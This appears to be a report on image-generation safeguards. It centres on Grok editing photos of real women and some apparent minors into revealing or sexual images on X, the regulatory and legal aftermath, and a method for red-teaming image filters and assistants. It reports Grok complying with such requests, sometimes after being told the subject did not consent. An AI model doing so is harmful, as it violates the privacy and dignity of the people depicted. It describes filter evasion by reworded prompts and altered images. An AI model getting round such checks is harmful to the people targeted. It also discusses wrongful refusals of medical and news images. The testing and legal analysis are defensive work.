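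In its reply to Disney and Universal, Midjourney argued that training on their films was fair use, a doctrine in US law that allows some copying without permission. It also pointed out that its terms forbid users to infringe copyright. A ruling on training would not necessarily decide whether a particular output infringes, and the question about outputs matters more to a platform that runs someone else's model.

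In December 2025, six months after suing Midjourney, Disney announced an agreement to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for the video generator Sora. The same clip of a character could therefore be authorised on one service and lead to a lawsuit on another, and a filter that examined only the clip could not distinguish the two cases.

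## Grok's edited photographs on X and the legal response

Unlike the evasions described so far, the largest known case of an assistant producing sexualised images of real people took no skill or persistence. In May 2025, people on X began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok to undress them. Grok replied publicly in the same thread with an edited picture, usually of the woman in a bikini or lingerie. The practice became a craze in late December, after X added a button for editing other people's posted pictures with Grok. Some users asked for sexual poses, and others for added blood and bruises.

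Very little of this was filter evasion, since users asked for the edits in a few plain words and Grok made them. Grok evidently recognised what was in the photographs, because it changed the right clothes on the right person. Its developer, xAI, banned pornographic depictions of real people in its acceptable use policy. A bikini isn't pornographic, so Grok may have been following its rules for many of these pictures, and in those cases the rules were at fault. Where Grok drew transparent clothing or sexualised a child, its safeguards failed too.

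Grok didn't carry out every request, even at the height of the craze. Reuters watched public requests for ten minutes on January 2, 2026, and counted 102 attempts to put somebody in a bikini. Grok complied fully with at least 21 of them and partly with seven more, so it accepted at least 27 percent in whole or in part. But users faced no penalty when Grok refused, and thousands of people were making requests.

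### How many pictures, and of whom

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published estimates of Grok's sexualised images on January 22, 2026. The Times counted 4.4 million images that Grok posted in the nine days from December 31 and estimated that at least 41 percent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the 11 days from December 29. It classified 65 percent of the sample as sexualised, which implies a total of about 3 million.

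The two results are closer than they look because CCDH's count included men and children and covered two more days. The hourly rates are about 8,300 images for the Times and 11,400 for CCDH. A researcher who tracked Grok's account for 24 hours on January 5 and 6 counted about 6,700 an hour.

None of these figures is the number of people Grok undressed. CCDH counted swimwear as sexualised and didn't examine the prompts or the original photographs, so its total includes pictures of people who were already in swimwear or who had asked for the edit themselves. The number of non-consensual edits is lower than 3 million, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much lower.

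Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That number is an estimate by CCDH, scaled up from 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children in a sample of 20,000. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, so "at least" is too strong. CCDH's category is also broader than the legal definition of abuse material in many countries. Elon Musk, who owns X, said in mid-January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. His statement and CCDH's estimate could both be true of the pictures on X, since a sexualised picture needn't show nudity.

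A third study, by the Paris-based nonprofit AI Forensics, has more detail on the targets. It drew on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from December 25 to January 1, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. About 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 percent of those people presented as women. Google's Gemini model classified 2 percent of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, though such age estimates are rough, especially around 18. Gemini also identified more than 350 public figures, who appeared in 6 percent of the images, and about a third of them were political figures. Most of the other targets were presumably private individuals, who are less likely to learn that a picture exists.

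The separate Grok app and website produced more graphic material. AI Forensics recovered 800 pictures and videos from them and judged that almost a tenth showed very young-looking people in photorealistic sexual activity. The sample included only files that researchers could recover, so the proportion can't be applied to everything Grok made there.

### Restrictions that left other routes open

X and xAI tightened Grok in stages. Each change closed one way of getting the pictures and left others open.

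| Date in 2026 | Change | What journalists found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Grok's account on X made pictures only for paying subscribers | Anyone could still use X's edit button or the separate Grok app and website |
| January 14 | X barred Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing | Verified X users and users of the app and website could still get such edits |
| March 19 | The image generator in the app and website became a paid feature | In June, Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women |

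The January 9 change limited Grok's image editing to paying subscribers but did not restrict what they could request. It may have deterred some people, because police can trace subscribers' payment details. But it also meant that X was charging for a feature that people were using to abuse others.

Reuters tested the January 14 ban. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and asked Grok to sexualise them. Grok did so for 45 of 55 prompts in the days around the announcement and for 29 of 43 about two weeks later. A fall from 82 to 67 percent in samples this small could easily be due to chance. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Grok sometimes complied even when the user had stated that the subject did not consent. The reporters did not use evasion here either, since they had given the model a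 reason to refuse.

In its October update, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reports that Grok's developer had blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing on the standalone service in January, and had since stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornography there. The restriction by internet address protects British children from seeing pornography on Grok, but does much less for a British woman whose photograph somebody edits in another country.

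The resulting rules depended on which button a user pressed, whether they paid and where they lived. They could also depend on who was in the picture, as the experiment with men's and women's photographs described earlier showed. Someone who tested only Grok's public replies in late January could have concluded that the problem was solved.

### When one company makes and publishes the picture

In January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post had more than 45 million views before X removed it after about 17 hours. The news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft's free image generator, Designer. Designer had filters against such pictures, so members reworded their prompts to get past them. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the explicit images, but it strengthened the filters. X temporarily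 blocked searches for Swift's name.

That case was filter evasion in the ordinary sense. Microsoft could have refused to make the pictures, and X, an unrelated company, could have caught them on upload. Someone also had to save each picture and post it from an account that X could suspend.

Grok made and published each picture in a single step. X had no separate upload to screen unless it chose to screen its own assistant's replies, and it was unlikely to suspend Grok's account. Every successful reply also showed other users that the request worked, which probably did more to spread the practice than any technique could have. This is the clearest real example of compliance authority, because people could see the platform's own assistant comply with these requests in public, thousands of times an hour.

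The design could have been safe, because a company that controls both the image generator and the social network can run checks before a picture is generated, before it appears and after users complain, with full access to the original photograph and the request. Microsoft and X did not share this access in 2024. X and xAI could run these checks, but they seem to have assigned few people to the task. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

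### Investigations, blocks and lawsuits

Asian governments acted fastest. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, Malaysia on January 11 and the Philippines on January 16. All three restored access within about three weeks. Malaysia and the Philippines did so after X or xAI added or promised safeguards. Several days after those two countries lifted their blocks, Reuters ran a second round of tests, in which Grok still complied with two thirds of prompts. The reporters were in the US and the UK, so the results don't show what users in Asia could do, but they are a reason to test such promises before accepting them. Japan sent X a written inquiry and warned of non-binding administrative guidance.

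The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission opened its formal case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. On December 3, Vergnolle still described the outcome as open. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* lists only two fines under the DSA so far: €120 million for X in December 2025 and €200 million for the shopping site Temu in May 2026. The fine on X predates the Grok case and concerned other matters.

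National authorities in Europe also opened cases. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February and summoned Musk to a hearing in April, which he did not attend. Ireland's data protection regulator began an inquiry in February, and by March the Irish police had 244 investigations into images made with Grok, about half of them concerning child abuse material.

Ofcom opened its case against X on January 12. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*, Ofcom planned to test X and Grok in February and March with its own accounts and devices. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, lists the case as open, with no provisional finding yet. After X fixed a fault in its age checks, Ofcom had dropped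 the parts of the case about protecting children from pornography to concentrate on illegal content. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a separate investigation on February 3, according to Ofcom (2026). It covers how the companies developed and deployed Grok, including whether they used personal data lawfully. In June, the Labour MP Jess Asato sued Grok's developer for misuse of private information.

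In the US, California's attorney general began an investigation on January 14, and nine days later 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop Grok from producing sexual deepfakes. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over sexualised pictures of her, including one based on a childhood photograph. The company countersued, arguing that its terms of service required her to sue in Texas. In March, three Tennessee teenagers sued over abuse images that a Grok user had made from their pictures, and the city of Baltimore sued under consumer protection law. Vergnolle also refers to unproven accusations that the company trained Grok on child abuse material and left out standard guardrails.

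Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June 2026 that Grok's image generation had broken the country's privacy law. The European and British platform regulators, which can impose much larger penalties, had not reached a decision on Grok as of their latest updates, nearly a year after the craze for editing photographs with it.

### Does the model's agreement protect the user?

Liability under the laws on intimate images generally depends on what the user did, what they intended and whether the person in the picture consented. Whether a model will carry out a request is not evidence of any of these.

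British law is the clearest. According to Ofcom's February update, it is illegal to share an intimate image of somebody without their consent, including an AI-generated one, and since February 6, 2026 it has also been illegal to create such an image or ask for one. A user may therefore have broken the law before the model responds. A user who reasonably believed that the person consented may have a defence, but the model's acceptance of the request is no basis for that belief, because the model has no information about whether they did.

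The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. It doesn't cover a user who makes an image and keeps it. When a user publicly asks Grok for an image, Grok's account posts the result, so a defendant could argue that X published it. A prosecutor would answer that the user knew the image would appear in public and used Grok to put it there. I find the prosecutor's argument stronger, at least for anyone who had seen Grok's earlier replies.

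The new EU ban also covers some users. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It prohibits a "deployer" from using an AI system to make intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The explanatory text states that this includes using a system whose provider failed to build adequate safeguards, so a deployer can't use the lack of safeguards as a defence. But the AI Act's existing definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Most people who sent Grok a photograph of a classmate or colleague therefore fall under national criminal law instead.

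The EU prohibition does not cover accidental generation, so a film-maker who asked for a poster and received unexpected nudity would not have broken it. This exemption depends on the user's purpose, even though the model would have generated the image either way.

### The gap around bikinis

Some of these laws do not cover the best-known Grok edit, which puts a person in an ordinary bikini. The EU ban applies to realistic pictures that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and its explanatory text excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. The Take It Down Act's definition also requires uncovered intimate parts or sexual conduct. British law is broader and can cover pictures of a person in underwear or see-through clothing.

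There are reasons for limiting the ban to images that show exposed intimate parts. Shops use AI to show customers how clothes, including swimwear, will look on them, and the EU text mentions this use as permitted. A ban on all revealing clothing would also cover a lot of satire and fashion photography. But the women whom Grok put in bikinis had not agreed to it, and the humiliation didn't depend on whether a nipple was visible. Canadian MPs amended a criminal bill to cover "nearly nude" images, but voted down a proposal to add pictures of people covered in blood or bruises.

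The EU ban also excludes edits that don't increase exposure or change the nature of a sexual act. An assistant could brighten a stolen intimate photograph or change its background without breaching the ban, though sharing the result could still be a crime under other laws. These statutes are a poor substitute for a platform's own rules, because a filter that blocked only what the EU ban covers would have let most of the bikini pictures through.

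### What EU law requires of the platform

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps wasn't in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and Parliament each added a version in March 2026, two months after the peak of the Grok craze. The ban has applied since December 2. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

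A provider breaks the ban if its system's purpose is to make non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, or if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A general assistant like Grok would fall under the second test. If a model accepts plain requests to undress people, as Grok did, that is evidence against the provider, because any investigator can repeat the request and record the result.

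Liability is harder to judge when users really do evade a filter. In April 2026, while the text was under negotiation, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German nonprofit, argued that companies with appropriate safeguards shouldn't be liable when others jailbreak or misuse their systems. It was particularly concerned about open-source developers, who can't monitor how people use a model after release. The counterargument is that a complete exemption would reward weak filters, because a company could call any successful request a jailbreak.

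The final law takes a middle position. It requires safeguards to take account of foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways of getting round them without significant technical modification, and it requires the provider to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The altered photographs described earlier seem to be covered, since they leave the model untouched and researchers have published the method. A provider could reply that no state-of-the-art safeguard reliably stops them and that the law requires only reasonable measures. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, and it would be useful for the guidelines to settle whether providers must guard against such photographs.

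The ban doesn't cover the pictures from last winter, so any case over them depends on the DSA. That law protects a platform from liability for illegal content supplied by its users, as long as the platform doesn't know about the content or removes it quickly after finding out. X could argue that users supplied both the photograph and the instruction. The counterargument is that the platform's own assistant produced the finished picture and posted it from its own account, so no user "supplied" it in the relevant sense. European courts have also refused this protection to services that play an active role in the content.

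The Commission may not need to resolve that question, because very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks of their services whether or not they are liable for a particular post. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, even though it was built into the network. One report classified the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. She concluded that the omission of Grok couldn't be a legitimate reading of the law, because Grok is either part of X or a related system. Users were already asking Grok to undress women in May 2025, within the period covered by X's last report, although X might argue that the craze began later.

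The omission could also affect how the Commission enforces the new ban. For AI built into a very large platform, the European Union's amended AI Act makes the platform's DSA risk assessment the starting point for supervision. If the platform leaves its assistant out of that assessment, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, starts without the information it needs, though it can still investigate afterwards.

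NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites remained accessible in the EU after the ban took effect. The report came out only a day after the ban began, so it is weak evidence of how well the ban will work. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

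### What UK law requires of the platform

Under the Online Safety Act, a platform must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it and remove it swiftly once aware of it. The law firm Katten notes that the act treats AI-generated content shared by users like content made by people. X therefore has the same duties even when its own model accepted the request to produce the content.

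X could argue that pictures posted by Grok's own account weren't user-generated content, because the act counts a bot as a user only if the platform doesn't control it, and X or its sister company controls Grok. But the act also includes content that a user generates with an automated tool, and the person who tagged Grok was using it as one. It would be odd if a platform had fewer duties for harmful pictures from its own bot than for those from someone else's bot.

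The act leaves a gap for the standalone Grok service. Ofcom says it largely doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes in a private exchange, unless the picture is pornographic or users can share it with each other through the service. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images there and had to rely on persuading xAI to add restrictions. Although the user commits an offence either way, a request that could put X under investigation if Grok answered it in public could leave xAI outside the act's main duties if Grok answered it in the app.

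In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Those measures address distribution, so they do little about the gap in how the law treats the creation of such images.

### Section 230 and generated pictures

In the US, the main dispute is over Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped to create or develop, even in part.

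Supporters of legal protection for Grok's developer argue that the user chooses the photograph and decides how to change it, while the model applies that instruction much as photo-editing software would. The same tool also makes harmless edits for other people, and courts have often protected services that offer neutral tools when users misuse them. Supporters also argue that without protection, companies would face a lawsuit over every bad output and would make their models refuse far more legitimate requests.

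The argument against Section 230 protection is that the user supplies only a clothed photograph and a sentence, while the model draws the body that makes the picture unlawful. In 2008, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not protect the flatmate-finding site Roommates.com for questions about sex and sexual orientation that it required users to answer, because the site had helped to develop the unlawful part of the content. The law did protect the site for whatever users wrote in an open comments box. On this reasoning, a generated nude is closer to the required questions than to the comments box. Senator Ron Wyden and former representative Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it wasn't meant to cover what generative AI produces.

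I think the second argument is better for pictures like Grok's, but it is weaker when a model only sharpens or crops a user's upload. Some plaintiffs try to avoid the question by suing over the product's design instead of its output. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed such a claim against Snap over a speed filter that allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because the claim didn't depend on treating the company as a publisher. The suits against xAI that focus on missing guardrails could make the same argument.

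Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions, so it is no defence to a charge under the Take It Down Act or the laws on child abuse material. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the company published the picture knowingly. If its filter had misread a disguised image, the company could plausibly say that nobody there knew what the image showed. It would be much harder for the company to say this about pictures that its assistant had been posting in public for weeks, after journalists and regulators had written to it about them.

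Since May 19, 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. The deadline is the same whether a user took the picture or the platform's own assistant produced it.

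## How to test a platform for this weakness

A test should establish how often prohibited images get past a platform's safeguards and which layer lets them through. Testers need written permission that names the accounts, the material and the dates, even if they work for the platform. Without it, the platform's security staff can't distinguish the test from an attack, and the testers may be breaking the terms of service or the law.

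### Four results that people call "success"

Suppose a platform's filter blocks all 200 of a tester's prohibited pictures in their original form. The tester uploads an altered copy of each and asks the assistant to edit it. This table shows what happens to the copies at each stage on a hypothetical platform.

| What happened | Copies | Share of all 200 | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
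| The filter changed its verdict to safe | 150 | 75% | – |
| The model accepted the request | 120 | 60% | 80% |
| The output broke the rule | 90 | 45% | 75% |
| The output reached another user | 6 | 3% | 7% |

The tester could truthfully report a success rate of 75, 60, 45 or 3 percent. The acceptance rate is 80 percent because it leaves out the 50 requests that never reached the model.

A changed verdict does little harm if a later layer blocks the picture, and a model that accepts a request may still return something harmless. A prohibited output may also stay in a private chat, where gore is less serious than an intimate picture of a real person.

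Published studies measure different outcomes. Alecci and colleagues measured only changes in filter verdicts. Zhang and colleagues measured verdicts, acceptance and outputs, but not how many other users a picture would reach. Comparing percentages from the two studies is therefore often meaningless.

### Write down the rule first

The tester should define a violation in writing before the test, with examples of borderline pictures. Otherwise the tester tends to adjust the definition to fit the results. Kharlapenko and colleagues revised their definitions during small pilot runs, when they noticed that harmless pictures were scoring well, and then froze them before the main comparisons. They still made minor adjustments for the stronger image generators, which makes results slightly less comparable between generators.

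The rule should also distinguish kinds of violation. *EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses six sets of rules about misleading adverts on Chinese shopping sites, developed with legal experts. GPT-4o named at least one correct category for 58 percent of the images but the exact set of categories for only 27 percent. That gap matters to a platform that sends gore and nudity to different review teams.

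Xu and colleagues had annotators recheck their labels when several AI models disagreed, using the models' answers as a reference. This catches careless mistakes, but it may also bias the labels towards those models, some of which the researchers then tested on the benchmark. Having a second person label the disputed images without seeing any model's answer is safer.

### Choose lawful material

Ordinary tests should not use child sexual abuse material. The UK government's factsheet on this material (2026) confirms that creating, possessing or distributing it is illegal, even when it is AI-generated. Drawings are not a safe substitute, because cartoon-like pictures may fall under a separate UK offence, according to a lawyer quoted in Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. OpenAI has noted that US law also forbids testing AI models with simulated material.

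The UK is creating an exception. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether a model could produce abuse images, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. Since June 29, 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed ministers to create a defence for authorised testers. The defence doesn't apply until ministers have made regulations and then authorised the particular tester, so a team needs a lawyer to confirm that both have happened.

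The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Authorisation may come with fees and conditions, and the regulations can make breaching those conditions a crime. According to The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing* (2025), the government planned to have experts design safeguards against leaks, and the children's charity NSPCC wanted testing to be compulsory.

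The exception covers testing whether technology can be used to create prohibited material or help someone create it. This includes testing an assistant that edits pictures. The exception less clearly covers showing abuse images to a filter that only classifies them, since the filter creates nothing.

Teams without authorisation can still test the systems around the filter. Antivirus companies have long used a harmless standard file that their products treat as a virus. A platform can similarly add the hash of an innocent picture to a test copy of its hash list, upload the picture, and check that the system blocks it and alerts the right people. This would reveal a broken connection to the list, but it would not measure how well a classifier recognises new abuse images.

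Teams should also run hash matching on any large collection of images before using it. In 2023, Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that many developers had used for training. Hash matching can block known images without a reviewer seeing them, as the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* explains. If a test unexpectedly produces what looks like an abuse image, the team should stop, keep the image out of any bug report, and follow a reporting procedure agreed with lawyers in advance.

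Tests involving adults need care too, because in the UK a tester could commit an offence just by asking for an intimate image of an adult without that person's consent. The people in the photographs should be consenting adults who know which company will receive the pictures, who will see the results and when the team will delete them. Prosecutors can bring a case up to three years after the offence, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026), so a team should keep records of consent for at least that long. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem in their clothing test by using AI-generated people, but a model might treat real photographs differently.

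Old test collections may now be illegal to possess. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that since November 6 it has been an offence to possess pornography showing strangulation, sex between relatives or sex involving someone under 16, even when adults are only acting these roles. The offence also covers pictures obtained before that date. People with a legitimate reason have a defence, but they have to prove it. The act's list of offences eligible for authorised testing includes strangulation but not the other two categories. Few tests of a general platform need any of this material.

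To test copyright moderation, a team can commission drawings of an invented character. The team then knows who owns the original and who has permission to edit it, which is rarely true of pictures from the web. It can't use these drawings to test whether a model recognises famous characters, so it needs licensed material for that.

### Record what happens to unaltered images

The tester should send every original picture through each layer and record the results before sending any altered copies. Otherwise, a picture that the filter misses even when unaltered looks like a successful evasion.

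Alecci and colleagues relied on each service's own verdicts here because the labels in public datasets can be wrong or follow a different policy. From a collection with 11 categories of unsafe image, they kept only the three that OpenAI's service covers for images. The service never checks images for the other eight, so they could have misread those results as evidence of how well it withstands edits.

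Harmless pictures should go through the same process, both unaltered and altered. If the platform blocks altered pictures of cakes as often as altered pictures of violence, it is probably reacting to the alteration rather than the content.

### Test each kind of failure separately

A combined score doesn't show what caused a failure, and different causes need different remedies, so each kind of failure described in the earlier sections needs its own comparison.

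| Kind of failure | Comparison to include | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated alteration | The same picture with random noise of equal strength | Blaming an attack for the effects of poor image quality |
| Two renditions in one file | Each rendition as an ordinary file, and genuine HDR photographs | Praising a filter that rejects all HDR photographs |
| Hidden message | The same message in plain type | Blaming poor vision when the model doesn't object to the message at all |
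| Harmful combination of picture and text | The same picture and text, each in a harmless combination | Praising a filter that blocks one word or one photograph |
| Request that the model reads correctly | The model's own description of the upload | Confusing a bad decision with a misreading |

Teams don't have to invent attacks for this. They can ask researchers who have published one to share test files under a confidentiality agreement.

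Engineers with access to the platform's internal systems can also turn the perception oracle, described earlier, into a real test. They replace the model's interpretation of a prohibited upload with its interpretation of a harmless picture, then check whether any later layer still blocks the upload. The test doesn't require an altered image, but it also doesn't show how likely an attacker is to deceive the model so completely.

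### How many attempts and how many pictures

If each attempt to get past the safeguards has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or 36 percent. A tester who makes 20 attempts therefore has a 36 percent chance of missing the weakness and a 64 percent chance of finding it.

The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent. If 5 percent of pictures always get through and the rest never do, submitting one randomly chosen picture 20 times has a 5 percent chance of success, the same as submitting it once. The tester should therefore repeat each request and report the results per attempt and per picture.

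Repeated attempts can succeed almost as often as they would if they were independent. Zhang and colleagues showed six models altered photographs of eight historical events and asked each model five times per photograph whether it was genuine. Claude Opus 4.6 called the photographs fake in 37.5 percent of attempts. At that rate, five independent attempts would succeed at least once for about 90 percent of photographs. The researchers fooled every model, including Claude, at least once on seven of the eight.

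The number of pictures can be misleading too. Alecci and colleagues calculated that they needed about 665 randomly chosen images to estimate a proportion to within 5 percentage points at 99 percent confidence, and they used 1,000. Their calculation assumes that each picture provides separate evidence. The filter experiments by Zhang and colleagues instead combined ten originals with ten targets, the harmless pictures that the model was meant to see.

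The 100 images made by pairing ten originals with ten targets are not independent cases. Suppose that eight originals get through with every target and two never do. Treating the 80 successes in 100 as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 71 to 87 percent. But the result depends entirely on the originals, so the tester really has eight successes in ten, which gives an interval of 44 to 97 percent.

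Most tests fall between these extremes. If *a* is the share of the variation in results due to the choice of original, and *b* is the share due to the choice of target, the 100 images give about as much information as 100/(1 + 9*a* + 9*b*) independent ones. With *a* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.1, that is about 22.

The choice of target seems to matter. In the nudity test, the Gemini image model accepted 94 percent of the images with one type of target and 70 percent of those with the other. A report should therefore include the full ten-by-ten grid of results. Testing 100 different originals with one target each would take the same amount of work and show more about how the platform treats prohibited pictures in general.

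Near-duplicates can also let one popular advert dominate the results. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues removed duplicates, sorted the remaining items into 300 groups of similar items and drew 20 from each.

### Inspect the outputs

A tester who counts acceptances without looking at the pictures doesn't know how many broke the rule. In their clothing test, Zhang and colleagues inspected about a dozen of the 81 edited pictures. Suppose they chose exactly 12 at random and all 12 showed the original woman. If a share *p* of the pictures showed somebody else, the chance of missing them all would be about (1 − *p*)^12. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is 22 percent, so at 95 percent confidence, up to about 22 percent of the remaining 69 pictures could still show somebody else.

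An exact calculation for a batch of 81 pictures allows for up to 16 that don't show the original woman, which would leave 65 that do. The finding that most requests succeeded therefore holds, but the 81 percent figure measures acceptance, and the rate of confirmed violations could be as low as 65 percent.

Inspecting all 81 pictures would have been easy. For a large batch, if 59 randomly chosen pictures contain no exceptions, the limit falls to 5 percent, and if 299 contain none, it falls to 1 percent. These sample sizes hardly change with the size of the batch, so a platform with 100,000 outputs doesn't need to expose its reviewers to thousands of them.

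Automated judges can check every output, but their errors can make violations look more or less common than they are. Kharlapenko and colleagues had three people label each of 433 DALL·E 3 pictures in categories other than nudity, and compared these labels with Gemini's. For graphic violence, 53 percent of Gemini's flags were correct, and it found 84 percent of the real violations. At those rates, 100 flags would imply about 63 violations (53/0.84), so counting flags would overstate the problem. For suicide, 47 percent of its flags were correct, but it found only 37 percent of the violations. There, 100 flags would imply about 127 violations (47/0.37), so counting flags would understate the problem.

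Those corrections are rough because they are based on 25 violations for violence and 19 for suicide. They also don't carry over to other generators. One older nudity detector found 11 percent of the violations in pictures from DALL·E 3 and 77 percent in those from Nano Banana 2. A team should have people label a random sample from its own test, including pictures that the judge passed, and use those labels to correct the automated count.

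Because human reviewers can also misjudge pictures, two should label each sampled picture separately, and a third should settle disagreements. The report should state how often the first two disagreed. If they disagree on a third of the pictures, the written rule probably needs more work before anyone attributes errors to the model.

The test should be designed to protect the reviewers' welfare. They should volunteer, know what kind of material to expect and be able to stop without giving a reason. Small, blurred or black-and-white previews reduce the shock but can make blood harder to recognise, so reviewers need to be able to open the full picture. The test's budget should cover short shifts and access to counselling, and a team that can't afford them should run a smaller test.

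### Measure wrongful refusals

A useful test also includes permitted pictures that resemble prohibited ones, especially from medicine, news and art, because a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score on prohibited pictures alone.

Platforms have made well-known mistakes with all three. In 2020, Instagram's automated systems removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms, although the rules allowed nudity in such posts. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google closed a father's account after he photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor, and kept it closed after the police cleared him. Facebook removed Nick Ut's photograph of children fleeing a napalm attack in 2016, and later blocked a picture of the Venus of Willendorf, a prehistoric figurine.

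These cases show that the problem is real, but they don't include error rates, and most predate today's VLMs. Published error rates for such pictures are hard to find. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model, misjudged more than half of the safe inputs and over a third of the unsafe ones. That result is too old and too general to predict how a current assistant treats a dermatology photograph.

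A platform has to measure how often its own model refuses permitted requests. Doctors, picture editors and curators should help choose and label the test images, and the set should exclude medical photographs of children. The team should report the refusal rate for each type of image separately. If medical pictures make up 1 percent of permitted requests and the model refuses 40 percent of them, they add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. Appeals are a poor substitute for testing because many people give up when their request is refused.

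Suppose a platform receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 break the rules. A stricter setting raises the share of violations it stops from 80 to 95 percent, but also raises the share of legitimate requests it refuses from 2 to 5 percent. It stops 150 more violations and refuses 2,970 more legitimate requests, or about 20 for each extra violation stopped. That may be worthwhile for intimate images of real people but not for fake blood in film posters.

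### Test the app as well as the programming interface

Researchers like to test through the programming interface (API) because it lets them repeat thousands of requests and record the settings. But most people use the app, where the safeguards may differ. API access also influences which products researchers study. Kharlapenko and colleagues left out Midjourney because it had no public API suitable for a controlled test.

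A sensible compromise is to run the large test through the API and a smaller one in the app, using the same pictures on the same day. The report should state the API's moderation setting, since a result from OpenAI's default setting doesn't apply to the more permissive one. The Grok case showed that the rules can also depend on the user's country, subscription and choice of button, so the app test should cover each important combination.

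Testers should use accounts created for the purpose, never their own. The father's experience with Google shows how much a person can lose when an automated system misclassifies a picture. The platform's safety team needs a list of the test accounts so that it doesn't report those accounts to the police or include their uploads in its statistics.

To find out whether an output would reach other users, the team can publish it to a closed group of test accounts or on a private copy of the platform. If neither is possible, the team can temporarily ban a harmless object, such as a particular toy, and see whether pictures of it get through. Publishing real violations to ordinary users would cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent.

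### Report the results and repeat the test

The report should give all four measures with their denominators, the number of originals, the attempts per picture, the judge's error rates and the wrongful refusals. It should also state the date, the model version and the route tested. OpenAI's recent image models came out months apart, so even a careful result may soon be about an outdated product. A company can also change a hosted model or its filters without changing the name.

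A team should keep a fixed set of pictures to detect changes in the platform and a fresh set to check whether any improvement extends beyond cases the developers already know. If the team tests only the fixed set, a patch for one prompt can look like a general fix, as OpenAI's first response to Mindgard's findings illustrates. Repeating a few unaltered controls every week can reveal unannounced changes with little effort.

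Outside testers should report a weakness privately before publishing it, and set a deadline because the company may never reply. Zhang and colleagues, for example, offered xAI a two-month embargo. The private report should let the company's engineers reproduce the problem. The public report can give the rates and the layer that failed without including the working prompts or files.

Kharlapenko and colleagues withheld their scoring criteria for hate and suicide because they considered the risk of misuse higher in those categories. This makes the results harder for outsiders to check. A trusted third party, such as a university or a regulator, could examine the criteria and confirm the figures.

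## How to reduce the weakness

The easiest measure is for the platform to stop treating the assistant's acceptance of a picture as evidence that the picture is acceptable. This doesn't require changing any model.

### Acceptance should not cancel a warning

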